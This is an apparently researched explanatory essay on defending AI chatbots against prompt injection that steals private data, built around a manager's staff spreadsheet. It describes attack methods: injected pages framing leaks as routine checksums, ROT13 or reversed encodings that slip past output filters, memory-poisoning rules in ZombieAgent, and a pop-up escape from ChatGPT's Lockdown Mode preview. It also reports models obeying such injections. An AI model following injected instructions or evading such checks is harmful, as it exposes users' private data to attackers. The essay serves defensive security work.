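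How well a trained model resists an attack can depend on what kind of data the attacker wants. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as assistants at a fictitious bank, using 16 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The injected text was an instruction to email out personal data the model had already seen during its task. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and about 40% of the time against Llama 4.

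Only Llama 4 leaked the password when the attacker asked for nothing else. When the attacker instead asked for details such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time. Some models that refused to send the password by itself leaked it when the attacker also asked for two other details. In a larger set of 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and none of AgentDojo's built-in defences stopped every leak.

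Providers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date. The pattern is still a concern for the staff spreadsheet, because an identity number is personal data but doesn't look like a password.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that wording matters too. In the test, a model received a web page to summarise and a secret token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted site, and it then chose one action. The tools only recorded what the model tried to do, so no data left the machine. An attack counted as a success if the model kept the secret after reading a clean page but leaked it after reading the poisoned one.

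Although the paper appeared in August 2026, the six models date from 2023 and 2024. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts that used ten familiar kinds of injection. Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of these so that the secret seemed to be a routine part of the job, such as a checksum or a configuration setting. Across eight versions, including the original, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and two versions worked every time. Five of the six models leaked far more often with the rewritten pages. The leak rate of the sixth, Mistral, had been the highest on the familiar attacks and barely changed.

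Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of the checksum version had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three such wordings would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked, though five paraphrases are a small basis for that estimate. Inventing a new pretext was harder. They wrote 13 new pages, and none succeeded in 130 trials.

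In a tool-using version of Llama 3.1, SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, but the model still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the rewritten pages. The test was outside SecAlign's intended use, because its developers had trained it to handle text rather than to guard a secret while using tools.

Rahman and Kim also tried their pages on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 trials produced a leak. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else was responsible. They counted only secrets that appeared in ChatGPT's reply, so the result doesn't show whether the product would also have blocked a leak through a web request.

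### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a way around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden answers). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

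In the automated attacks, a program proposed an injection, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues tried this on two defences that rely on prompts. One marks off trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a contest with over 500 human participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

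One successful injection presented the attacker's task as an access check that the model had to complete before it could help the user. Rahman and Kim's checksum worked in a similar way, as did the 2025 email's claim that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details. In each case, the model could follow the attacker's instruction while treating it as part of its job.

These tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and sometimes full access to the model's internal workings, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often a web page would fool the manager's chatbot. The tests do show that a score near zero on old attacks is poor evidence of safety against new ones. An attacker can also buy a subscription to the same chatbot and practise on it.

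### Filters on incoming text and outgoing requests

A filter can be a separate language model that only looks for attacks. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o mini judge whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, sign or encode a secret. It flagged all 80 pages it saw from the rewritten family and no clean ones. When the same model summarised those pages, it leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials. A separate check can therefore catch an instruction that the model misses while working on something else.

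This test favoured the filter, because its prompt described the kind of attack to look for and nobody tried to hide the attack from it. OpenAI says such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

Other filters inspect what the model is about to send. Rahman and Kim's first filter searched outgoing requests for the exact secret, and GPT-4o got past it every time the page told it to reverse the text. Their second filter could undo reversal and several common encodings, so it stopped those leaks, but it missed every leak that used ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet. ROT13 would not hide an identity number because it leaves digits unchanged, but the five-character code that a sandbox program can produce would hide one.

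According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, many of the company's products use "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently.

The second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. For example, an instruction to fetch a page of "detailed figures for employers" might seem too harmless for the probe to flag, and the classifier might miss the resulting web request for the same reason.

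### Results from the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its red-teaming contests. The attacks were designed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test of injections in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for the earlier model.

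Anthropic's July card also uses Gray Swan attacks, but a different set of 1,130. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of failing on a single attempt and a 2.0% chance of failing at least once in 15. These figures can't be compared with Astra's 8.5% because the attacks and safeguards were different. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

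Anthropic also ran three tests intended to approximate attackers who adapt. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browser use.

| Test | Attempts | Success rate, model alone | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
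|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which activity is safest. In the browser test, Claude Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model, failed in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The smaller Sonnet 5 failed in only 0.93% without safeguards, so a more capable model isn't always harder to fool.

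Attackers broke none of the 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of real ones, that result would still be consistent with attackers breaking about 2% of real scenarios. The data don't support *The Decoder*'s headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic had not yet opened Opus 5 to its usual bug bounty, in which outside participants attack the latest model directly. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5.

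Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for an earlier test against an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 1% rate and 100 attempts:

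```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider cuts the success rate to 0.2%, the attacker's chance falls to about 18%, but making 500 attempts raises it back to about 63%.

Repeated attempts at an attack are not independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows more slowly than it would if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and more than 99%.

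Some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread across about nine of the 14 scenarios. An attacker may therefore gain little by retrying in a resistant scenario, but can succeed repeatedly after finding a weak one.

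Attackers also learn from failure, so later attempts may be better. A page that works on one person's chatbot may well work on others that use the same model. Anthropic notes that one malicious page can affect any AI agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a target. A hundred visits to such a page could therefore lead to many thefts or none.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An attacker who has to split the identity number across several web requests needs every request to get through. If a filter had an independent 20% chance of catching each request, a six-part message would get through in full only about 26% of the time.

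### Is a 95% filter good enough?

Many companies sell filters that they claim catch 95% of attacks. Willison argues that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade", because attackers can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways and need only one that works, and nobody knows how to block them all reliably. He therefore advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the lethal trifecta.

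The labs present training and filters as layers that reduce risk while keeping the chatbot useful. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much the worker can give away and looks for signs of fraud, but it still lets the worker issue refunds.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether it is reasonable to combine private data with web access while some risk remains.

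OpenAI's comparison works well for limited, recoverable losses, such as a refund. It works less well for the spreadsheet, because one successful request can reveal the finance director's identity number, and that disclosure can't be undone. Willison's standard also comes from web security, where a developer who relies on a filter that catches 95% of attacks has passed up a much stronger fix, separating instructions from data. Language models lack that separation, so the alternative to relying on a filter is to give up one of the tools or restrict how they work together.

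The laboratories' argument is strong for attacks that already circulate on the web. A filter that stops 95% of them greatly reduces thefts from users, and some of the attack success rates measured in 2026 are well below 5%. Willison's objection is stronger when a determined attacker can practise on the same product, and Nasr and colleagues' results support him in that case.

### Asking the user

OpenAI also has a check for cases where the model has been fooled. When Safe Url, the system behind the public-index rule, asks the user to confirm a request, it shows the information that would be sent.

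OpenAI also gives Astra a written policy on when to stop and ask, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. The company tested this in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tasks resembled the accidental leak of an employee's details more than a theft. The table shows how often two kinds of harm occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
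|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions for both models, but it reduced exfiltration only for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably because a model can easily recognise a purchase but may not realise that a message or web address contains something private. The test doesn't measure whether real users would read the question before agreeing.

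A policy that relies on the model to ask the user for permission is weak against prompt injection. In Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, the injected text included an instruction not to ask. Safe Url is better protected because its check doesn't depend on the model choosing to consult the user.

The manager still has to understand what the confirmation dialog is asking. If the chatbot tries to send an employee's name and identity number to a search engine, a dialog that displays both makes the problem obvious. A deliberate theft is much harder to recognise. The manager probably doesn't know the finance director's number by heart, and nine digits at the end of a web address could be an article number. If a program has encoded the number as five characters, or the model spells it out by choosing which ordinary pages to visit, the dialog shows nothing that looks private. The name of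 the website may not help either, because the manager expected the chatbot to visit unfamiliar sites for industry figures.

Users are less likely to decide carefully when they see warnings often. Suppose a research task makes 100 web requests and a check wrongly flags 2% of them, so the user sees two false warnings per task. If an attack occurs in one task out of 10,000, users will see about 20,000 false warnings for every attack.

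OpenAI says Safe Url rarely needs to step in, which should help users take its warnings seriously. But a check that flags fewer requests may also miss more thefts. The manager could make a better decision if the dialog showed that the number came from the identity column of the staff spreadsheet. To do that reliably, the software would have to track where the number came from, even after a program had changed its form.

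## Keeping the dangerous combination out of one session

A provider can restrict which tools work together in a conversation, so that the chatbot never has both the finance director's identity number and a way to send it out. Unlike a confirmation prompt, which relies on the manager to judge a single web request, this protection works even if the model, the filters and the manager all fail to detect an attack. However, it also limits what the chatbot can do.

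### Permissions for the whole set of tools

An office that approves tools one at a time may approve both the sandbox and the browsing tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to test whether approved capabilities can combine to produce an effect nobody intended. In one example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

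OpenAI advises companies to limit what an agent can read and what it can send. Even if a person has to approve every message, the agent may leak private data through another permitted route.

For a chatbot, such limits are simplest to apply to a session, meaning one conversation with its own context. The rule would cover combinations of tools, so a session could have the staff spreadsheet or live web access, but not both.

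*AgentCap* (2026) describes software that enforces such rules. In one test it blocked both forbidden combinations. In another it blocked three malicious calls and still completed the intended work, whereas a system that left every tool available let all three through. These small, controlled tests show that the software can enforce a list of forbidden combinations, but not that anyone can write a complete list.

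The software should also withhold the tool instead of telling the model not to use it. *Concordat* (2026) argues that a model follows a rule in its prompt only until something pressures it to break the rule, but it can't call a tool it doesn't have. The downside in that study came from what the model did when it couldn't act, and better instructions could address that. For example, a chatbot without web access might invent the industry figures unless its instructions tell it to report that they are unavailable.

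*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that a permission should not last a whole session. In the proposed system, a language model drafts a short-lived permission for the current task, using the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool definitions and the running environment. Each source can fill in only certain parts of the draft, and the draft can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. A conventional program checks the draft before any action takes effect.

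Short-lived permissions would stop the model from reopening the spreadsheet after it finished the manager's task, but the identity numbers it had already read would still be in the context. A ban on web requests therefore has to last as long as the context does.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, sets a limit for each session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

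- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. The words "change state" extend the trifecta to harms such as deleting files or making payments. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition because the trifecta covered only data theft. He considered Meta's rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection was reliable.

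When a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, with a person or another reliable check approving its actions. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

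Meta's original diagram of the rule labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state "safe". Willison objected that this pair can do harm even without access to private data, and Meta later changed the label to "lower risk". Meta's definition of B partly addresses this objection because it covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B should have nothing important to damage.

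The exception for supervision depends on how reliable the supervisor is. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that asking a person is impractical for an agent working in the background.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent lacks C. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. To remove C, Meta suggests that a person confirm bookings and payments, and that the assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. Restricting addresses limits what the assistant can communicate but doesn't remove C, because the assistant can still spell out data by choosing which existing addresses to visit, as ChatGPT did in Radware's ZombieAgent attack.

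An agent with only B and C meets the rule but can still leak data by mistake, for example in a search query. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes.

### The Chinese Wall policy

Financial firms had a similar problem long before chatbots. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) turned this restriction into rules for a computer system, where the files a user has already opened determine which ones they may open next.

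The system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". A new analyst can open any company's files, but after that can't open files belonging to that company's competitors.

| Already opened | Oil Company A | Oil Company B | Bank A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Oil Company A | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Oil Company B | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

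To decide whether an analyst may open a file *r*, the computer checks every file *c* that the analyst has opened before. It grants the request only if this condition holds for all of them:

```
class(c) ≠ class(r)   or   company(c) = company(r)
```

A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because the computer may refuse an analyst's request on Tuesday that it would have granted on Monday.

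Another rule covers writing. Suppose Ann can read files on Oil Company A and Bank A, while Ben can read files on Oil Company B and Bank A. If Ann copies Oil Company A's plans into a bank file, Ben can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's file only if they have opened no other company's confidential files. Everyone may read "sanitized" information, which disguises the company it came from, but users who have read confidential files can't add to it.

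A live web request falls under both rules because it reads a page and also writes an entry in the outside server's log. If the chatbot's software treats every live request as writing to a public place, the write rule blocks all of them once the model has read the staff spreadsheet. The model can still make requests before that point, as in Meta's one-way switch.

A single history also has to cover all the tools. Brewer and Nash warned that if the computer kept a separate history for each program, a user could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each. A chatbot that kept separate histories for the sandbox and the browsing tool would have the same flaw.

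Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argued that attaching the access history to a person was too restrictive. Under Brewer and Nash's rules, an analyst who had read two companies' files could no longer write anything. Sandhu pointed out that a dishonest analyst could always leak a secret by telephone, so the computer should guard against hostile programs running in an honest analyst's name. It should restrict each running program and leave the analyst free to work on several companies through separate programs.

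This suggests keeping a history for each chatbot session. The manager could open the spreadsheet in one conversation and browse the web in another, but the company would have to trust the manager not to paste identity numbers between them.

*APPA* (2026) includes a history rule for AI agents. After a forbidden event, such as reading a private file, the agent cannot clear that event from the record. Only an authority registered in advance can grant an exception, and each exception covers a single call. If the manager had that authority, they could let the chatbot send one employee's licence number to the official register without restoring its general web access.

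### Three ways to set up the manager's session

The manager wants to compare staff service with industry figures. The table applies the Rule of Two to three possible sessions.

| Session | Untrustworthy inputs | Private data | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | Possible inside the file | Yes | No |
| Web only | Yes | Only from the manager's messages, memory or connected apps | Yes |
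| Web first, then file | Yes | Only after the switch | Only before the switch |

In a file-only session, the chatbot can read the spreadsheet but can't search or fetch live pages. The provider also has to block outside images, link previews and connected apps that could send data. The chatbot can still calculate the department averages, but the manager has to find the industry figures and upload them.

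An instruction hidden in a spreadsheet cell could still change the answer. It might make the model leave out everyone with more than 20 years of service, for example, which would make the averages too low. The session also depends on the sandbox's network block, so a gap like the one in ChatGPT's name lookups would let the identity numbers leak.

In a session with only web access, the chatbot can find the industry figures but can't open the spreadsheet, so an injected instruction can't make it read the file. The manager has to make the comparison by hand or paste in the department averages from another session.

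Those averages resemble Brewer and Nash's sanitized information, which is safe only if it combines enough data that people can't work out where it came from. If a department has one employee, its average is the length of time that person has worked there.

A session without a private file can still contain private data. The manager might mention an employee by name, or the chatbot might remember details from an earlier conversation. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, including when it runs GPT-5, that could let attackers steal private information from users' saved memories and chat history. In Meta's example of a web research assistant, the user's first message may also contain private information, and Meta recommends telling users how the assistant might share it.

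**Web first, then file.** This session can do the whole comparison if the software enforces the order:

1. The manager uploads the spreadsheet, but the application keeps it out of the sandbox and the context.
2. The model searches the web and collects the industry figures.
3. When the model asks for the spreadsheet, the application shuts off live web access and only then releases the file.
4. The model calculates the averages and compares them with the figures it has collected.

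This order keeps the web requests independent of the spreadsheet. If a hostile page causes the model to open the spreadsheet early, the manager loses web access sooner, but no data leaves.

The switch has to be permanent for that session. Deleting the spreadsheet would not remove the numbers from the context, and a summary of the conversation might repeat them. The manager has to start a new session to browse again.

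This rule is inconvenient when the file raises a new question. If the spreadsheet has a department of field technicians and the model hasn't already collected a figure for that occupation, it can't look one up. It also can't check an employee's licence online, because that request must include private data. The rule would block even a harmless search for public holidays, since the software tracks only whether the model has read the file, not whether a particular search depends on it.

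Any hostile instruction the model read on the web is still in the context when the file arrives. The model may follow it and distort the comparison, or write a link that contains the finance director's number and ask the manager to click it. The application therefore has to restrict links in the answer as well as requests by the browsing tool.

### Memory between sessions

Separate sessions offer little protection if the chatbot carries private data from one to the next. Suppose it saves the finance director's identity number to memory during a file-only session. A later web-only session might load that memory and then read an attacker's page. Each session would seem to follow the Rule of Two, but the later one would have all three properties.

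ChatGPT's memory, which Radware notes is on by default, can carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. In ZombieAgent, Radware planted rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory that took effect each time the user returned, so the attacker didn't have to reach the user again.

ChatGPT already had a rule against one risky combination. According to the news site SecurityWeek, it normally could not use memory in the same chat as connectors, which give it access to services such as email. Radware got around this with a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file made ChatGPT save new rules to memory. Under those rules, ChatGPT had to read memory first, then carry out the attacker's instructions from an email, and only then answer the user. It also had to save any sensitive information the user shared. The ban evidently did not stop ChatGPT from using memory before a connector,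 so a rule against a combination needs to cover both orders.

Old permissions can persist in memory too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory returned a withdrawn policy that conflicted with a current ban, such as a ban on sending out a secret. In 62 runs, one agent made an unsafe decision and recorded it. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated that decision in 42 of those runs. Filtering what the second agent read from memory reduced that number to 13.

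The tools were decoys that recorded attempts without carrying them out, so these figures don't measure how often data would leak. They do suggest that an agent's bad decision can persist after the session ends. The two controls that reduced every measured effect to its baseline both acted before the agent read anything.

The manager's simplest precaution is to turn memory off in any session that opens the spreadsheet, and to keep web sessions from saving memories that file sessions will load. The provider could also keep separate memories for the two kinds of session. Meta does not say whether saving a memory counts as changing state under the Rule of Two. Counting it would be prudent, because a saved memory can take private data out of a session that has no web access.

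The provider's own systems can connect sessions as well, as Check Point Research showed with the package server that ChatGPT's sandboxes shared.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal and small business accounts in June. It originally said the setting was for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and that most users did not need it. Lockdown Mode resembles the file-only session, except that ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages.

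| Feature | Effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | The user can't approve network access |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, but the user can still upload files |
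| Memory and sharing conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change |

Cached pages make browsing safer because ChatGPT reads these stored copies inside OpenAI's own network. The website receives no request, so the attacker's server has nothing to log. This also stops the model from leaking a number by visiting a series of indexed pages that spell it out, because the attacker can't see which pages the model reads.

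In terms of the Chinese Wall policy, a live fetch both reads a page and writes to an outside log. Opening a cached page only reads, so the manager can look up industry figures even after the model has read the spreadsheet. The protection fails if ChatGPT fetches a page live when the cache has no copy, because an attacker could then have the model request a new address containing the identity number. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its controlled network when ChatGPT browses in this mode.

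An attacker's page can still be in the cache, and it might contain a hidden instruction for the model to report a false industry average or recommend a particular pension adviser. Lockdown Mode makes it harder for the attacker to receive the manager's data, but it does not make the answer trustworthy.

Connected apps can also leak data. On personal accounts, OpenAI blocks any live access or writing to outside services that conflicts with Lockdown Mode's protections. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not turn off every app, and administrators decide which remain available. OpenAI advises against writing to a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but notes that the app can supply private data for an attacker to steal through another route.

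Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and later turn it back on. If the manager turned it off after the model had read the spreadsheet, live browsing would return while the identity numbers were still in the context. A Chinese Wall rule would block this and require a new chat. The manager can get the same protection by never turning Lockdown Mode off in a chat that has handled private data.

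Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode because it restricts outbound requests with fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker could fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was worth losing features for people at higher risk but was not for everyone.

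Willison's inference is reasonable. By default, ChatGPT can still make live requests to pages in OpenAI's public index, and the choice of pages can carry data. But most people aren't targeted by a determined attacker, and many would lose features they use every day if they turned on Lockdown Mode. The manager's staff spreadsheet is a good reason to turn it on, even if the manager leaves it off for other work.

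### The HTML preview bypass

OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. On 5 November 2026, Check Point disclosed a way around the mode that did not use the browsing tool, the code sandbox or a connected app. OpenAI had fixed the problem on 18 September.

The weakness was in the preview ChatGPT shows when it writes a web page for the user. The preview runs the page's code inside the chat app, so OpenAI put it in nested frames, which are isolated areas within a window. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the frames kept the page away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and the app asked for the user's approval before the page could contact an outside site.

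OpenAI had also changed the function that pages use to open new windows, so that the app could intercept direct attempts. But the frames still had permission to open pop-up windows, which could run outside the preview's restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that Check Point created another frame inside the page. That frame had an unmodified copy of the window-opening function, so its pop-up escaped both the preview's sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

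```
chat → HTML preview → pop-up window → attacker's server
```

The attacker first had to get the hostile page into the conversation through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, the pop-up opened without a click. A user who chatted with a malicious GPT could have their messages sent to the attacker with nothing visible on the screen. If the manager's chat included the finance director's identity number, that number could have leaked the same way.

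The attacker could also use the pop-up to show a fake ChatGPT update and persuade the user to install malware. In some cases the attacker could replace the main window with a fake login page. OpenAI fixed the problem by removing the two permissions that allowed it, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked.

A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same preview. It let an attacker's code run with the victim's access to ChatGPT after the victim opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different.

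OpenAI isolated the page in the preview and controlled its ordinary connections, but missed the pop-up windows that the page could open. The model doesn't call a pop-up as a tool, so an inventory of its tools would not include one. A reviewer applying the Rule of Two to the list of features that Lockdown Mode disabled might therefore have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT could no longer communicate externally.

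A provider can look for such gaps by recording all traffic that leaves the user's device and the provider's own network during a test session. It can also make the chat app block every outside connection and new window that no rule permits, including those opened by features nobody thought to list.

Besides restricting the session's outbound requests, the manager can reduce the risk by keeping untrusted content out of it. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still read cached pages, files from strangers and custom GPTs, so an attacker may get an instruction into the session and then need only one overlooked way to get data out. If the session contains only the manager's own questions and a spreadsheet from a trusted payroll system, the attacker has no way to make the model open an overlooked pop-up, which makes the pop-up much less useful to them.

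## Tracking private data from tool to tool

Separate sessions protect the finance director's identity number by removing a tool, but this also blocks harmless searches. A provider can keep both tools available if software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before any data leaves. This applies the information-flow control that Denning described for conventional programs to a language model's tool calls.

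### Labels for secrecy and trust

The software attaches two labels to each piece of data. The secrecy label lists who may read it, and the trust label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for combining these labels. When a model or tool produces a result from several inputs, only people who may read every input may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted.

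```
readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)
trusted(result) = trusted(input 1) and trusted(input 2)
```

In the manager's conversation, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's question | Everyone | Yes |
| Staff spreadsheet | The manager | Yes |
| Web page with industry figures | Everyone | No |
| Comparison of the spreadsheet with the page | The manager | No |

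Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The secrecy policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read it. The trust policy allows a call that could do harm only if no untrusted data influenced it. Anyone who runs a website could receive a web request, so the secrecy policy should let a web address contain only data that everyone may read.

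Someone has to assign the first labels, and the check can fail if one is wrong. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and public by default. That default is risky if a manager types an employee's name into the chat, so a provider might label both messages and uploads private unless the manager changes the setting.

### How the check stops the theft

Suppose the attacker's instruction has fooled the model, and nothing has detected it. The software handles the theft as follows:

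1. The application labels the uploaded spreadsheet as readable only by the manager.
2. The model runs a program that prints the finance director's identity number. The sandbox's output inherits the label of everything the program could have read, so only the manager may read it.
3. The output enters the context, which takes on the same label.
4. The model writes an address that ends in the nine digits. The address inherits the context's label.
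5. The software compares that label with the recipient, an outside website, and refuses the call.

The check does not examine the digits, so a program can't evade it by rewriting the number as five characters. It also stops accidental leaks, because it applies regardless of why the model put the number in the address.

However, this simple version would also refuse every later web request, as a strict reading of Denning's rule for combined data requires. Such caution can prevent an agent from completing its tasks. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to a basic agent running GPT-4o, its completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

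A more precise method might identify which parts of the context affected an answer. Costa and colleagues describe one that looks for a smaller set of messages that still gives a comparable answer, then regenerates the answer from that set alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. But the model has to run more than once, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists such repeated execution among the reasons that tracking is slow.

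### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stops labels from spreading by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES replaces the name with the data just before the call.

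For the manager's comparison, the model could ask the sandbox for the department averages and receive only a variable name, such as `#run_code_0`. Its context would still contain nothing private, so it could search the web. FIDES would put the page the model finds in a second variable, because the text is untrusted. The model would pass both names to a program that makes the comparison, and the result would go to the manager. If the model put `#run_code_0` in a web address, FIDES would substitute the averages along with their label, and the policy would block the call.

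Sometimes the main model can't continue without information from a variable. It can then query a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the variable but has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, and the main model can limit its form, for example to yes or no. The main model can also read a variable directly, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

This would stop the model from exploring an unfamiliar spreadsheet by printing the first few rows and reading them. But FIDES can label each field of a result separately, so a provider could let the model see the column names while hiding the rows, as long as the column names aren't private themselves.

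FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the sequence of tool operations in a run, and let *d* and *d'* be two sets of stored data that differ only in their private parts. If we replay the same operations on both, the public results must match:

```
public part of g(d) = public part of g(d')
```

An operation that copies the finance director's salary into an address fails the explicit secrecy test, because a different salary would produce a different address. But the test permits what Denning called implicit flows. If the agent chooses between two fixed pages according to the salary, a replay requests the same page whatever the salary is, so the run passes, although noninterference would forbid the choice.

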